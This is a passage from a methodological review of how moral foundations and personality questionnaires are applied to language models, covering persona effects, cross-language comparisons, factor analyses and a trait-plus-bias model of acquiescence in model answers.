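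DaVinci2's conservative result and Kirgis's liberal one come from different kinds of measurement, so they don't contradict each other and can't be read as a trend over time. DaVinci2 rated abstract considerations and statements, and was scored by its distance from groups of known political leaning. Kirgis's models rated the wrongness of particular acts and were scored by their difference from the average of all Americans, so a "liberal slant" there means a shift in the liberal direction, not a match with actual liberals. Finding out how much of the change is due to the models would require giving both instruments to old and new models and scoring them in the same way. Kirgis's trend with capability may not hold for today's models, since developers have replaced nearly all of these systems.

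### What happens when a model plays a part

Assigning a model a political identity in a prompt does not always bring its answers closer to those of people with that identity. In *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, telling DaVinci2 that it was politically liberal reduced its distance from online liberals from 4.03 to 2.53. But telling it that it was conservative increased its distance from online conservatives from 1.23 to 2.44, largely because its fairness score fell too far. The researchers suspected that the model had learned a caricature of conservatives from its training text.

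Münker's results are similar. The liberal persona brought six of the seven models closer to the online liberals, but the conservative persona moved five of the seven further from the online conservatives. This is partly due to the flat-profile problem, because a model that is already near the conservatives without a persona has little room to move closer.

People also imitate conservatives inaccurately. Graham and colleagues asked participants to fill in the questionnaire as a typical liberal or a typical conservative would. When the distance measure is applied to their published averages, the imagined liberal is 0.5 from real liberals, but the imagined conservative is 2.8 from real conservatives. The all-3s respondent is closer to real conservatives, at 1.0. On fairness, for example, participants guessed that conservatives would score 2.4, but the real figure was 3.1. The sample had more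 than twice as many liberals as conservatives, and liberals were the least accurate about both groups, so a more balanced sample might do better. Still, a model that learned about conservatives from what people write about them could be expected to make this mistake.

The researchers tried to push DaVinci2 toward one foundation at a time, with an odder result. Of the prompts they tried, the one that most raised purity relative to the other foundations was "You believe that some people are more important than others," which has no obvious connection to purity and sounds more like authority. None of the prompts raised fairness without raising care.

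*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* measures the effect of characters more systematically. Its researchers asked each model to answer as 100 different characters, with each question repeated ten times, for 30,000 requests per model. They calculated two quantities:

- Robustness is R = 1/σ̄, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of repeated answers to the same question in the same character, averaged over all questions and characters.
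- Susceptibility is S, the standard deviation of a question's mean answer across characters, averaged over all questions.

Robustness ranged from about 3.3 for Grok 4 to 108 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which corresponds to typical variation between repeats of 0.30 and 0.01 points, respectively. Susceptibility ranged only from 0.66 to 1.04, so for every model, changing the character moved an answer much more than repeating the question did. In the table of human scores, liberals and conservatives differ by an average of 0.68 points per foundation, so a change of character can easily shift scores as much as a change of political camp. Averaged over all models, one character scored 4.40 on purity and another scored 1.02.

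The researchers attribute robustness to post-training, when developers shape the behaviour of a model that has already learned from a mass of text, because a model's family explained 96 percent of the differences in the logarithm of robustness. They attribute susceptibility to the earlier stage, pre-training, because it differed little between families. But the attribution is a guess, because models from one family usually share both stages and the benchmark included no models from before post-training. High robustness also doesn't show that a model has a moral outlook, since a program that printed 3 every time would have infinite robustness and zero susceptibility.

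Given these results, a score without an assigned persona describes only the character that a model plays by default, under one wording of the prompt. Developers may still want to know about that character, since most users encounter it.

### Other languages and countries

*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* gave each model the MFQ-2 100 times in each of eight languages. It told the models not to apologise, add disclaimers or use words such as "cannot" or "however", which made refusals less likely but also made the conversations unusual. The study compared four languages it classed as Western (English, French, Spanish and Russian) with Arabic, Farsi, Chinese and Japanese. The table shows the average for the Western languages minus the average for the other four, on the questionnaire's 1 to 5 scale.

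| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5 Turbo | MistralNeMo | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care | .37 | .63 | .84 | .45 |
| Equality | −.48 | −.08 | .26 | .24 |
| Proportionality | .04 | .92 | .60 | .45 |
| Loyalty | .07 | .57 | .47 | .69 |
| Authority | −.22 | .34 | .27 | .68 |
| Purity | .26 | .32 | .24 | .19 |

MistralNeMo and Llama 3.1 scored higher in Western languages on all six foundations, by about 0.45 on average. Their moral concerns may all be stronger in French than in Farsi, but it is at least as likely that the models give higher numbers in some languages regardless of the question, or that the translated answer options differ in strength. GPT-4o-mini's differences averaged almost exactly zero, but its profile still changed with the language, with less weight on equality and more on care in the Western languages.

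Nearly all these differences are statistically significant, but that means little because the tests treat 100 answers from one model as if they came from 100 respondents. Enough repeats would make even a trivial fixed difference between two translations significant.

The study also concludes that the models do not impose English moral norms on other languages, partly because the models' scores vary by language. But its pairwise tests found mostly small and non-significant differences between English and the other languages, with Spanish the main exception. If English norms did dominate, scores in other languages should be close to the English ones, so these tests do not support the conclusion.

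*Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, a later paper by Münker, kept the questionnaire in English and told six models which of 19 countries to answer for. It then measured the distance between each model's answers and the human averages for that country. The paper calls these distances mean differences, but one of them is 4.79, and two answers on a 1 to 5 scale can differ by at most 4. The average distance is smallest for South Africa, at 1.24, and largest for Japan, at 2.97.

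The paper concludes that the models represent Western countries better than non-Western ones, but its own figures don't show this. The average distance is 1.57 for the five European countries and 1.42 for the five African ones, and New Zealand, at 1.77, is represented worse than every African country.

Its most informative result concerns Mistral 7B, the model with the worst overall fit. On 34 of the 36 items, the paper found no significant difference between the answers this model gave for different countries. Yet the distance between its answers and the human averages ranged from 1.71 for Japan to 4.79 for Egypt. If the model gives nearly the same answers for every country, most of that range must come from differences between the Japanese and Egyptian respondents. Mistral 7B's answers happen to be closer to the Japanese averages, which is not evidence that the model contains any information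 about Japanese morality.

Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, base their main conclusions on language models' decisions about moral scenarios. They also give the models the questionnaire in several languages, with multiple wordings of the prompt, but report the results only in an appendix, as a "complementary diagnostic". They warn that direct answers to psychological questionnaires may depend on the prompt and need not reflect stable values. They also note that the appendix's chart of scores still comes from an earlier set of languages.

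### How the factor labels get lost

Papers on language models often describe the five foundations as better established than psychologists do. *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* describes moral foundations theory as "a factor analysis" of the foundations behind "most of the variance" in people's intuitive ethical judgments. Kirgis also writes that the theory uses a factor analysis, and gives this as a reason it suits statistical methods that reduce many scores to a few dimensions.

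In fact, the list of foundations predates any factor analysis of it. The claim about variance is also doubtful, because many of the questionnaire's items load only weakly on their foundations.

The list of foundations also changes within some papers. The abstract of *Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* includes liberty among the five factors, although the MFQ-30 has no liberty items and the rest of the paper uses the correct five. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* mislabels two foundations of the MFQ-2 in its description but uses the correct names in its results by item. Someone who read only the description would think that the models had answered questions about freedom from oppression, and would miss that two of the scores, equality and proportionality, represent rival ideas of fairness.

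These slips affect how readers interpret the scores, though not the scores themselves. The foundations are a hypothesis about people. Whether a model's answers divide along the same lines is a separate question, and researchers cannot settle it from the model's five average scores. If factor analysis had discovered the foundations, a researcher might reasonably treat them as known dimensions of morality and ask only where a model falls on each.

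## Whether models' answers show the expected factors

Researchers need many differing sets of answers to find out whether language models' answers divide into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity.

### What counts as a sample

Researchers have used repeated runs of one model, different models, and one model playing many characters as respondents, and a purity factor would mean something different in each case.

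| Respondents | What differs between them | What a purity factor would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs of one model | Chance, and earlier answers in the same conversation | When the model happens to rate one purity item higher than usual, it rates the others higher too |
| Different models | Training data, later training, size | Models that rate one purity item higher than other models do also rate the rest higher |
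| One model playing many characters | The description in the prompt | The model portrays people as differing in purity as a whole |

The covariance between two items shows where such a factor can come from:

Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ) = E[Cov(xᵢ, xⱼ | g)] + Cov(E[xᵢ | g], E[xⱼ | g])

Here g is whatever distinguishes the respondents, such as the model or the character. The first term is the covariance of the answers across repeated runs with the same g, averaged over g. The second is the covariance of the average answers across different values of g. If a researcher asks each item in a separate conversation, one answer can't influence another, so the first term is zero and only differences between models or characters can produce a factor.

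Andersen and Dichas (2026), in *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30*, wanted to know whether six open-weight models showed the same pattern of correlations as a sample of 1,282 Norwegians. Among the Norwegians, care correlated with fairness at .61, and loyalty, authority and purity correlated with one another at .64 to .67. Correlations between these two groups of foundations were much weaker, from .08 to .37. But the models had been asked every item in a new conversation. When Andersen and Dichas simulated many respondents by drawing the answer to each item separately from a model's probabilities, the correlations were about zero, and more runs would not have raised them.

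This also limits what researchers can do with earlier data. *Whose Morality Do They Speak?* used its 100 runs per language only to compute averages. *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models* calls its 50 runs per model and country a "synthetic population", but the runs for one country share a prompt and differ only by chance.

A model that never varies its answers can't be factor-analysed, because a correlation divides by the standard deviations of both items, which are then zero. Peereboom and colleagues had to exclude GPT-4 Turbo because it answered several items identically in all 401 runs. Researchers can instead look for the foundations in a model's internal activations, which doesn't require varied answers. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews this approach.

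*Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models* probably has the best existing data for a test of the MFQ-30. It published the answers that 15 models gave while playing each of 100 characters, but did not test their factor structure. A hundred characters is a small sample for a five-factor model with 70 parameters, and combining the 15 models' answers would repeat the same characters without adding new ones. Even a good fit would show only that models portray people as the theory describes them, which they could have learned from text about the theory.

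### Moral judgments across models

Nobody appears to have published a confirmatory factor analysis of the MFQ-30 or the MFQ-2 on language models' answers. The direct evidence consists of two exploratory results and a study that ranks values.

For each of 21 models, Kirgis averaged the ratings of the Moral Foundations Vignettes within each foundation, then calculated rank correlations between the foundations' averages. Loyalty, authority and purity had the strongest correlations, as the theory predicts for the binding foundations. Loyalty correlated only weakly with fairness, and purity only weakly with liberty, which also fits the theory. But care correlated strongly with purity and authority, and not strongly with fairness. This is nearly the reverse of the Norwegian pattern, in which care correlated at .61 with fairness and only .18 with authority, though the Norwegians answered a different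 questionnaire.

Kirgis suggests that care correlates with purity and authority because all developers want to avoid toxic output. That can't be the whole explanation, because training that affected every model equally would move the averages and leave the correlations unchanged. Developers would also have to differ in how strongly they train against toxic output. Another possibility is that some models rate all violations more harshly than others do, which would raise the correlations between all foundations. That would explain the correlation between care and authority, but not why the one between care and fairness is weak.

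Twenty-one models are too few to decide between these explanations. Even if they were independent, an observed correlation of .5 would have a 95 percent confidence interval from about .1 to .8. But six come from OpenAI and four each from Anthropic and Google, and models from the same developer cluster together in Kirgis's analysis. If each of the six developers counted as one respondent, the interval would run from about −.5 to .9. Six foundations also give 15 correlations, so one or two surprising values could easily arise by chance. The correlation between the binding foundations is more credible because it appears in three pairs and the theory predicted it beforehand.

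The analysis also starts from foundation averages, so it can't test whether the scenes are grouped into the right foundations. If half the purity scenes belonged with authority, for example, it wouldn't show this. Kirgis ran a principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which respondents differ most. The first direction mostly reflected loyalty, and the second contrasted purity with fairness and liberty. Neither closely matches the binding group as a whole.

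*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues, 2026) seems to contain the only factor analysis of the MFQ-30 itself across models, reported in one row of an appendix. Of the 50 models studied, 34 answered every item. The researchers analysed 32 items, including the two attention checks, and kept two factors. The first accounted for 23.5 percent of the variance and the second for roughly another 10 percent, calculated from the published shares.

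The two factors might be the individualizing and binding groups, but judging by their number alone, they could just as well be a general tendency to give high ratings and a reaction to a few unusual items. The sample is also so small that a real but modest purity factor could easily go unnoticed. In random data with 34 respondents and 32 items, the largest dimension typically accounts for more than a tenth of the variance. The result is therefore compatible with two, five or seven foundations.

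### Ranking 140 values

Instead of using rating scales, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, had 35 people and 12 models sort the same 140 value statements by priority into nine columns, each with a fixed number of places. Only eight statements fit in the top column, so a respondent can't rate everything highly. The statements come mainly from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic human values, and the researchers used the moral foundations as additional labels.

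They then correlated people with one another, whereas an ordinary factor analysis correlates items. Each factor is a shared outlook, described by a typical ordering of all 140 statements. They found three and named them Empathic Protection (22 people), Civic Decency (8) and Liberty & Accountability (5). These are types of people rather than types of moral concern, so we can't use the study to determine whether there are five foundations.

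Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperature settings. For each model and setting, the researchers tried to extract three dimensions from the differences among the ten rankings. They then checked whether statements that lay close together on the human dimensions also lay close together on the model's. The correlations between the two sets of distances were at most .176, and some were slightly negative. Two Qwen models gave no result at either setting, and Gemini 3 Flash gave none at temperature zero, because their rankings varied too little to yield three dimensions.

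The human and model dimensions measure different things, although Zheng and colleagues call the procedure symmetric. The human dimensions describe how 35 people differ from one another, while a model's dimensions describe how its own rankings vary. A model could rank the statements as a typical Empathic Protection person does, with only small random variation. Its dimensions would then describe that variation and match the human dimensions poorly.

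A simpler comparison in the same paper avoids this problem. The researchers correlated each model's average ranking with the most similar of the three human outlooks. The median correlation was .143 and the maximum was .332, so the resemblance was weak by this measure too. But when they reworded the prompt for GPT-5.1, its old and new average rankings correlated at only .10 at one temperature and .30 at the other. Although each average came from only three runs, these low correlations suggest that at least one model had no stable ranking to compare with the human outlooks.

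### Personality questionnaires as indirect evidence

All the other evidence about factor structure comes from questionnaires on subjects other than morality. It shows how models answer rating scales, but a model's answers to a personality questionnaire could fail to show the expected factors even if the model has coherent moral concerns.

Peereboom and colleagues gave the HEXACO-60, which measures six personality traits with ten items each, to 365 British people and ran it about 400 times on each of three GPT models. Each model run put all the items in one prompt, so the answers could influence each other. The published six-factor model fitted the human answers only moderately (CFI .75, RMSEA .07), about as poorly as the MFQ-30's five-factor model fits in many samples. For GPT-3.5, the program estimated some correlations between factors above 1, and for GPT-4 it found no solution.

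An exploratory analysis of the same answers showed a clearer contrast between humans and models. In the human data, items mostly grouped with others from the same trait. In both GPT models, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reverse-keyed items from different traits, so the runs seem to have differed mainly in how readily the model agreed. The researchers repeated the analysis at ten fixed temperatures and found no sensible structure at any of them.

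On a second questionnaire, about dark traits such as sadism, GPT-3.5 scored higher than people on sadistic cruelty. Its answers also correlated differently from people's, which the averages alone would have hidden. Honesty and humility correlated with cruelty at −.33 in people but at .40 in GPT-3.5, meaning that runs scoring higher on honesty and humility also tended to score higher on cruelty. In both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the items shared too little variance to justify a factor analysis.

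Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, had three language models answer the BFI-2 as 100 characters, because without characters the models' answers varied too little to analyse, even at higher temperatures. The BFI-2 is a 60-item questionnaire for the Big Five personality traits, with three subscales per trait. The table gives the CFI of three factor models when each character answered all items in one conversation. The first two columns are averages over the five traits.

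| Respondents | One factor per trait | Three subscales per trait | All five traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | .79 | .90 | .71 |
| GPT-4 | .78 | .55 | .58 |
| GPT-3.5 | .74 | .39 | .36 |
| Llama 2 | .49 | .61 | .32 |

The first two columns are more informative than the last, because the human figure in the last column comes from a different Big Five questionnaire and a sample of 100 tends to make a 60-item model look worse than it is. A model with one factor per trait fits the answers of people and GPT-4 equally badly, so that column doesn't show whether GPT-4 differs from people. Adding the subscales raises the human fit to .90 and lowers GPT-4's to .55. The human answers have a structure here that GPT-4's lack, and a badly designed questionnaire can't be the only reason.

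The reliability scores did not indicate a problem with the models' answers. Alpha was .92 for GPT-4 and .94 for Llama 2, compared with .87 for people, so a researcher who reported only alpha would have concluded that the questionnaire works better for models.

Münker (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs through Survey Item Factor Correlation*, found a similar failure with the Humor Style Questionnaire, which measures four styles of humour. None of the six models' answers reproduced the four styles. Subsamples of the human participants agreed closely with one another, so noise in the human data can't explain the difference.

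Models fail in different ways. In *Delving Into the Psychology of Machines* (2025), several models simulated students answering a questionnaire about learning. Claude's and Gemini's answers came closest to the theoretical structure, but in both, three of the questionnaire's scales (learning strategies, interest in the subject and self-regulation) merged into one factor. In three other models' answers, the reverse-keyed items did not group with their scales.

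The same merging appears when language models simulate workers. In *Probable but Not Valid* (2026), the average correlation between two items was .22 among 263 people but typically .36 in models' answers, and the largest dimension accounted for 28 percent of the variance in people's answers but 49 percent in models'. An earlier audit, *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), found that models' answers to each item varied only about half as much as people's, and that subscales distinct in people's answers merged into a single dimension.

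These findings seem to conflict with Peereboom's, where items varied together too little or in arbitrary ways. The choice of sample probably explains much of the difference. Repeated runs of one model differ by chance, so their answers have little structure. When a model plays characters, it seems to portray a good employee as good at everything, which gives the answers too much structure of one kind.

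The second audit also warns against a popular measure of similarity. Tucker's φ compares the loadings a and b of the same items in two groups:

φ = Σaᵢbᵢ / √(Σaᵢ² × Σbᵢ²)

If the loadings in both groups are spread evenly between .5 and .8 but in completely unrelated orders, φ is still about .98, because every loading is positive. That is above the .85 that researchers often treat as fair similarity. On a questionnaire about work engagement, ten of 37 models did no better than chance when the auditors compared their results with those from shuffled items. A study that reported a high φ for the MFQ-30 would need the same check, because all the questionnaire's items are scored in the same direction.

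### One component across 45 questionnaires

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families, by far the largest collection. They first judged that the original items of five Big Five questionnaires did not make sense for a language model but that adapted versions did. Even with the adapted items, differences between models accounted for only 3 percent of the variance in scores, and four of the five traits correlated at .92 or above. Comparisons of base models with their instruction-tuned versions suggested that alignment training shifts scores toward socially desirable traits. If developers apply that training to different degrees, several traits would rise or fall together across models, and factor analysis would yield one dimension instead of the several found in people.

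Plisiecki and colleagues looked for such a dimension across 45 questionnaires, on subjects from anxiety to political attitudes. They gave each item separately to 50 models. They combined each model's answers to a questionnaire into one score, weighting the items by the questionnaire's first factor, and then ran a principal component analysis on the 45 scores. The first component accounted for 47.1 percent of the variance and the second for 12.0 percent. Thirty-two of the scores correlated with the first component at more than .5 in absolute value.

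This doesn't contradict the 3 percent, because Plisiecki's group standardized every score, which removes information about how large the differences between models are. Models may differ only a little, but mostly along one dimension. The figure is also based on summaries that already favour each questionnaire's leading dimension, so it would probably be lower for the raw items.

The researchers named the component the Pinocchio dimension because it partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. They offer three pieces of evidence:

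- An analysis of the items' wording linked one end of the component to words for bodily symptoms and distress, such as dizziness and grief, but it explained only about 7 percent of the differences between items.
- The researchers also asked the models to answer as a typical human. On some items, such as those about inner speech, the models then disagreed much less. A score built from the items with this pattern correlated at .864 with the component.
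- Three psychology students rated 289 of the items without seeing any model's answers. Items about inner life correlated positively with the component (.225), and socially desirable items correlated negatively (−.385).

The .864 is high partly because the score and the component come from the same answers, so any tendency that runs through many items would raise it. The students' ratings, which are independent of the models' answers, gave more modest results. Six rated properties together explained 22.1 percent of the variation in items' links to the component. Social desirability was the stronger of the two main predictors, so "a willingness to claim experiences" describes only part of the component.

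Models from the same developer can score very differently on this scale. GPT-5.4 scored 1.4 and GPT-5.4 Pro scored −10.3, while scores across all models ranged from −10.3 to 8.1. This makes deliberate company policy a less likely explanation.

Few items in the MFQ-30 describe feelings or sensations, so the experiential part may matter less there than in a questionnaire about anxiety. Social desirability is a more obvious threat, because it could raise a model's care and fairness scores together for reasons that have nothing to do with an individualizing foundation.

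### A survey that passed

In *AI Psychometrics*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion. They gave GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-3 a survey about Amazon's product recommendations, 500 times each, and compared the answers with those of 248 people. The survey's 13 items measure how useful people find the recommendations, how easy they are to use, and whether people intend to buy from Amazon again. All items loaded above .5 on their own factors, except one in LLaMA-2. Alpha was .85 or higher for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and the three concepts remained distinguishable in all four models.

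The variation came from an unusual procedure in which the researchers began each run by giving a random question a random answer from 1 to 7. The model then answered the remaining questions in random order, with all earlier answers visible. If the first answer was a 7 for how enjoyable recommendations are, a model answering consistently would give high answers to the other items on usefulness. Because the attitude came from the researchers' random answer, the resulting factor shows that the model can identify which statements go together. That is a real ability, and Li's group describe their subject as psychological reasoning, but it isn't evidence that the model has an attitude toward shopping.

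The survey was also a much easier test than a moral or personality questionnaire. Two of its items nearly repeat each other, one saying that it is easy to learn how to use the recommendations and the other that it is easy to learn how they operate. Li's group assigned items to concepts in advance and checked the strength of the loadings, but did not report a CFI, an RMSEA or a test of invariance. They counted a model as agreeing with people as long as usefulness and ease of use both predicted buying intentions positively and significantly. Ease of use had the larger effect in people (.65, compared with .22 for usefulness), whereas usefulness had the larger effect in all four models (for example, .46 compared with .30 in GPT-4o).

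Sühr and colleagues had also fixed the first answer and let the model continue, but the five personality factors did not appear. The two studies differ in length, subject, question order and statistics, so it is unclear which difference mattered. Someone could find out by using Li's random starts with the MFQ-30 and fitting a confirmatory model.

Even a good fit would be ambiguous, because models can often identify what a questionnaire is meant to measure. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (2025) gave models an item and the definition of a trait and asked whether the item measured that trait. The models' average F1 scores, which penalise both missed and false matches, ranged from .69 to .83, where 1 is perfect. A model that can identify three items as being about purity can answer them alike without valuing purity.

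### Telling a bad questionnaire from a different respondent

If a researcher fitted the five-factor model to language models' MFQ-30 answers and got a CFI of .72, the fit would be poor, but no worse than it was for the people in the Edinburgh sample. Because the factor structure of people's answers is itself disputed, a poor fit could be due to the models, the questionnaire or both.

Comparing the models' answers with people's would be more informative than comparing them with the theory. Without choosing a factor model, a researcher can check how closely the correlations between items agree in the two groups. Human subsamples, which Münker used, provide a baseline for this agreement. If two random groups of people agree at .9 and models agree with people at .85, the models' answers have nearly the same structure as people's, even if the five-factor model fits neither. If models agree with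 people at only .2, their answers have a different structure.

To separate the two causes, the researcher would also need to give the same people and models a second questionnaire whose structure is well established in people. If the models reproduced the human structure on the second questionnaire, but the five foundations fitted people's and models' answers equally badly, the MFQ-30 would be the likely cause. If the models did not show the expected structure on either questionnaire, the cause would be the models or the way the researcher sampled them. Sühr and colleagues came close to half of this design when they fitted the BFI-2's subscales to both people's and models' answers.

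It would make sense to test measurement invariance only if a common structure fitted both groups. *In Silico Development of Psychometric Scales* (2025) follows this order for simulated respondents, checking the structure before testing invariance. Most of this work could begin with characters played by models, since these are easy to produce in large numbers, but the results would be about how models portray people. Claims about models' own values need several hundred models that aren't near-copies of one another, and the largest set that anyone seems to have factor-analysed on the MFQ-30 has 34.

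## Tests for response bias and inattentive answering

A language model can answer a questionnaire consistently without responding to what the items mean. In an early example, *Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model* (2023) gave OpenAI's GPT-3.5 a moral foundations survey about 1,000 times. In 99.6 percent of runs, the model described itself as strongly conservative, the last option on the list. When the order was reversed, it described itself as strongly liberal in 99.3 percent of runs. Its ratings of moral considerations shifted only partly to match the new label. By the sum of absolute differences, the self-described liberal model's ratings were still closer to those of human conservatives than to those of human liberals, moderates or libertarians.

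*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* tested 17 newer models on the MFQ-30 and two tests of prejudice, then reversed the order of the answer options. This does not change what any answer means, but most models changed a notable share of their answers on all three tests. Other changes had less effect. When the items were reworded, most models were about as consistent as 150 Americans who answered both versions. Most models also kept at least three quarters of their answers when the prompt ended with a question mark instead of a colon.

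### Separating trait from bias

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, treat each answer as a combination of trait, bias and noise:

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here x is a respondent's answer to one item and m is the midpoint of the scale. The trait θ is the answer the respondent would give to an ordinary ("forward") item if nothing else affected it. The bias b is a constant push toward high or low numbers, and the noise ε varies from item to item. The value of k is 1 for forward items and −1 for reverse-keyed items, so the trait moves answers to the two kinds of item in opposite directions, while the bias moves them in the same direction.

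Over many items the noise averages out. The respondent's mean answer is then F = θ + b on forward items and R = 2m − θ + b on reverse-keyed ones. Subtracting one mean from the other removes the bias, and adding them removes the trait:

θ̂ = m + (F − R)/2

b̂ = (F + R)/2 − m

Suppose a model rates neuroticism items from 1 to 5, averaging 4.2 on forward items, such as one about worrying, and 3.8 on reverse-keyed items, such as one about keeping cool. It has agreed both that it worries and that it stays calm. Its estimated trait score is 3 + (4.2 − 3.8)/2 = 3.2, slightly above the midpoint, and its estimated bias is (4.2 + 3.8)/2 − 3 = 1.0. A researcher who used only the forward items would report 4.2 and call the model neurotic.

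With many respondents, the same logic shows how much of the variation between them comes from bias. If trait and bias are independent, with variances σθ² and σb², then F and R each have a variance of σθ² + σb², ignoring noise. Their covariance is σb² − σθ², because the trait enters the two means with opposite signs. The correlation between F and R is therefore

ρ = (σb² − σθ²) / (σb² + σθ²)

and rearranging gives the bias share:

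σb² / (σθ² + σb²) = (1 + ρ)/2

The share is 0 when respondents differ only in the trait (ρ = −1) and 1 when they differ only in bias (ρ = 1).

### Bias in 56 models

Meyer and colleagues tested 46 open-weight models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, and ten proprietary ones, including versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok. Their 29 instruments were the five scales of a 300-item Big Five questionnaire, which 20,993 people had also answered, and 24 questionnaires and tasks about risk-taking, for which they had data from 1,507 people. Each model answered each item in a new conversation at temperature zero and counted as one respondent.

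On neuroticism, the correlation between forward and reverse-keyed means was −.82 in people and +.68 in models. The bias share is therefore (1 − .82)/2, or 9 percent, in people and (1 + .68)/2, or 84 percent, in models. Across the five personality traits, the bias share ranged from 9 to 16 percent in people and from 81 to 90 percent in models. Five models gave the same answer to all 300 items, but excluding them lowers the models' share only to about 78 to 87 percent.

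These percentages describe differences between models, so they don't mean that bias makes up most of any one model's score. If every model were equally agreeable, even tiny differences in bias would account for all the differences in their scores. But the models' estimated traits clustered near the midpoint of the scale, so there was little sign of a strong trait that they all shared.

The equation also shows why reverse-keyed items stop bias from inflating alpha. After a researcher flips the answers to reverse-keyed items, two items with the same keying have a covariance of σθ² + σb², and two with opposite keying have σθ² − σb². Bias therefore raises the covariance of every pair on a scale with only forward items. On a long scale with equal numbers of forward and reverse-keyed items, its effects nearly cancel and the average covariance is close to σθ².

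Meyer and colleagues found almost exactly this pattern. On instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, the models' answers to different items correlated at .61 on average, and alpha ranged from .85 to .96. On balanced instruments, the average correlation fell to about zero, and alpha was as low as −.52 on one task. Across the 29 instruments, the share of reverse-keyed items correlated at −.95 with the consistency of the models' answers, compared with −.41 in people. Difficulty with negation doesn't explain the result, because the positive correlations between forward and reverse-keyed means barely changed when the researchers excluded reverse-keyed items containing a negation.

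Larger open-weight models were only slightly less biased than smaller ones, and none of the correlations with size was statistically significant. Proprietary models had an average absolute bias of 0.23, compared with 0.48 for the open-weight models. Meyer and colleagues report 0.09 for the average person, but averaging over thousands of people cancels biases that point in opposite directions, so the median individual is a fairer comparison. Proprietary models had about the same bias as the median person on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as much on openness and extraversion.

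The study is also limited to personality and risk, so nobody knows whether the percentages would be similar on a moral questionnaire. Bias was larger on the risk instruments (0.51) than on the personality scales (0.30), which suggests that it varies by subject. Ten proprietary models are too few for standard statistical tests. The equation also leaves out how easy an item is to endorse. If every respondent finds it easy to agree both with worrying and with keeping cool, the estimated bias is too high for everyone, but the bias share doesn't change because adding a constant to F or R leaves their correlation the same.

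*Machine individuality* (Kriegmair and Wulff, 2026) provides evidence that models also differ in more than bias. Kriegmair and Wulff had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how concrete or how funny each word is. They separated each model's constant tendency to rate high or low from its distinctive reactions to particular words. The distinctive reactions accounted for 16.9 percent of the variance on average, and a model's reactions on one scale helped predict its reactions on the others. They report substantial bias on the morality scale, where models rated their agreement with a statement relating the word to morality or rules. Some of that bias may reflect a real difference between models, because a model that associates more words with morality would also give higher ratings throughout.

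### What the MFQ-30 can still show

The *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* has only forward items, so a researcher can calculate F but not R. Meyer and colleagues did not test any moral questionnaires, so applying the equation to this one is an inference.

If the bias is the same for every item, a model's score on foundation f is

S_f = θ_f + b

The five scores give five equations with six unknowns, one trait for each foundation plus the bias. Nobody can solve them, because raising every trait by half a point and lowering the bias by half a point would produce the same scores. But the bias drops out when a researcher subtracts one score from another:

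S_care − S_purity = θ_care − θ_purity

A model that scores 4.3 on care and 1.3 on purity has those same trait levels if its answers are unbiased. If a constant bias adds 1 point to each score, its trait levels are 3.3 and 0.3. The gap is 3.0 either way, so a constant bias cannot explain why the model rates care items higher than purity items.

Comparisons between models are less secure because each model has its own bias. If a second model scores 2.3 on purity, the one-point difference could come entirely from a tendency to choose higher numbers. Comparisons with human groups have the same problem, since a general tendency toward higher answers can change which group a model is nearest to, as it does for the respondent who gives the same answer throughout. Across many models, a bias that is the same for every item would also add σb² to the covariance of every pair of items. The result would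 look like the general factor in people, which could also be acquiescence, and it may contribute to the dimension that Plisiecki and colleagues found across 45 questionnaires.

Response bias cancels out of a comparison between foundations only if the average bias is the same for each foundation. If a model tends to choose higher numbers on relevance items than on judgment items, the bias still cancels because each foundation has three items in each format. It would not cancel if a researcher compared the care relevance items with the purity judgment items, or if the model refused to answer some of the purity judgment items.

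A bias that varies by item is a bigger problem than a constant one. If a model adds 1.5 points to four of the six purity items because it has no clear view on them, and nothing to any other item, its purity score rises by a full point. A true gap of 3.0 between care and purity then looks like 2.0. The ends of the scale can have a similar effect. If a model already gives care items the top rating, an upward bias raises only its purity score. Meyer and colleagues found that models' biases were fairly stable within one questionnaire and less so between questionnaires and tasks, so a roughly constant bias is plausible for the MFQ-30 but not established.

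### The Norwegian study

The Norwegian study by Andersen and Dichas tested the MFQ-30 directly. It used six models (Gemma 4 E4B, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-8B, Qwen2.5-1.5B and two versions of NorMistral, which specialises in Norwegian) and 1,282 human respondents from a web panel. Answers ran from 1 to 6, and each foundation score was the sum of six answers, so scores could range from 6 to 36.

They scored each item by averaging the possible digits, weighted by the probability that the model gave to each as its next output, rather than using the text the model wrote. The method was sensitive to the prompt, and one NorMistral model almost always chose 1 when the Norwegian word for "Answer:" was missing from the end. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* scored written answers instead, because earlier work had found them more reliable than first-output probabilities.

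Andersen and Dichas used the two attention items to check whether the models responded to content. To pass, a respondent had to answer the math item in the lower half of the scale and the item about doing good in the upper half. A respondent who always gives the same digit fails, and one who picks digits at random passes 25 percent of the time. Andersen and Dichas required models to at least match the 92.2 percent pass rate of the human sample, from which earlier researchers had already removed inattentive people.

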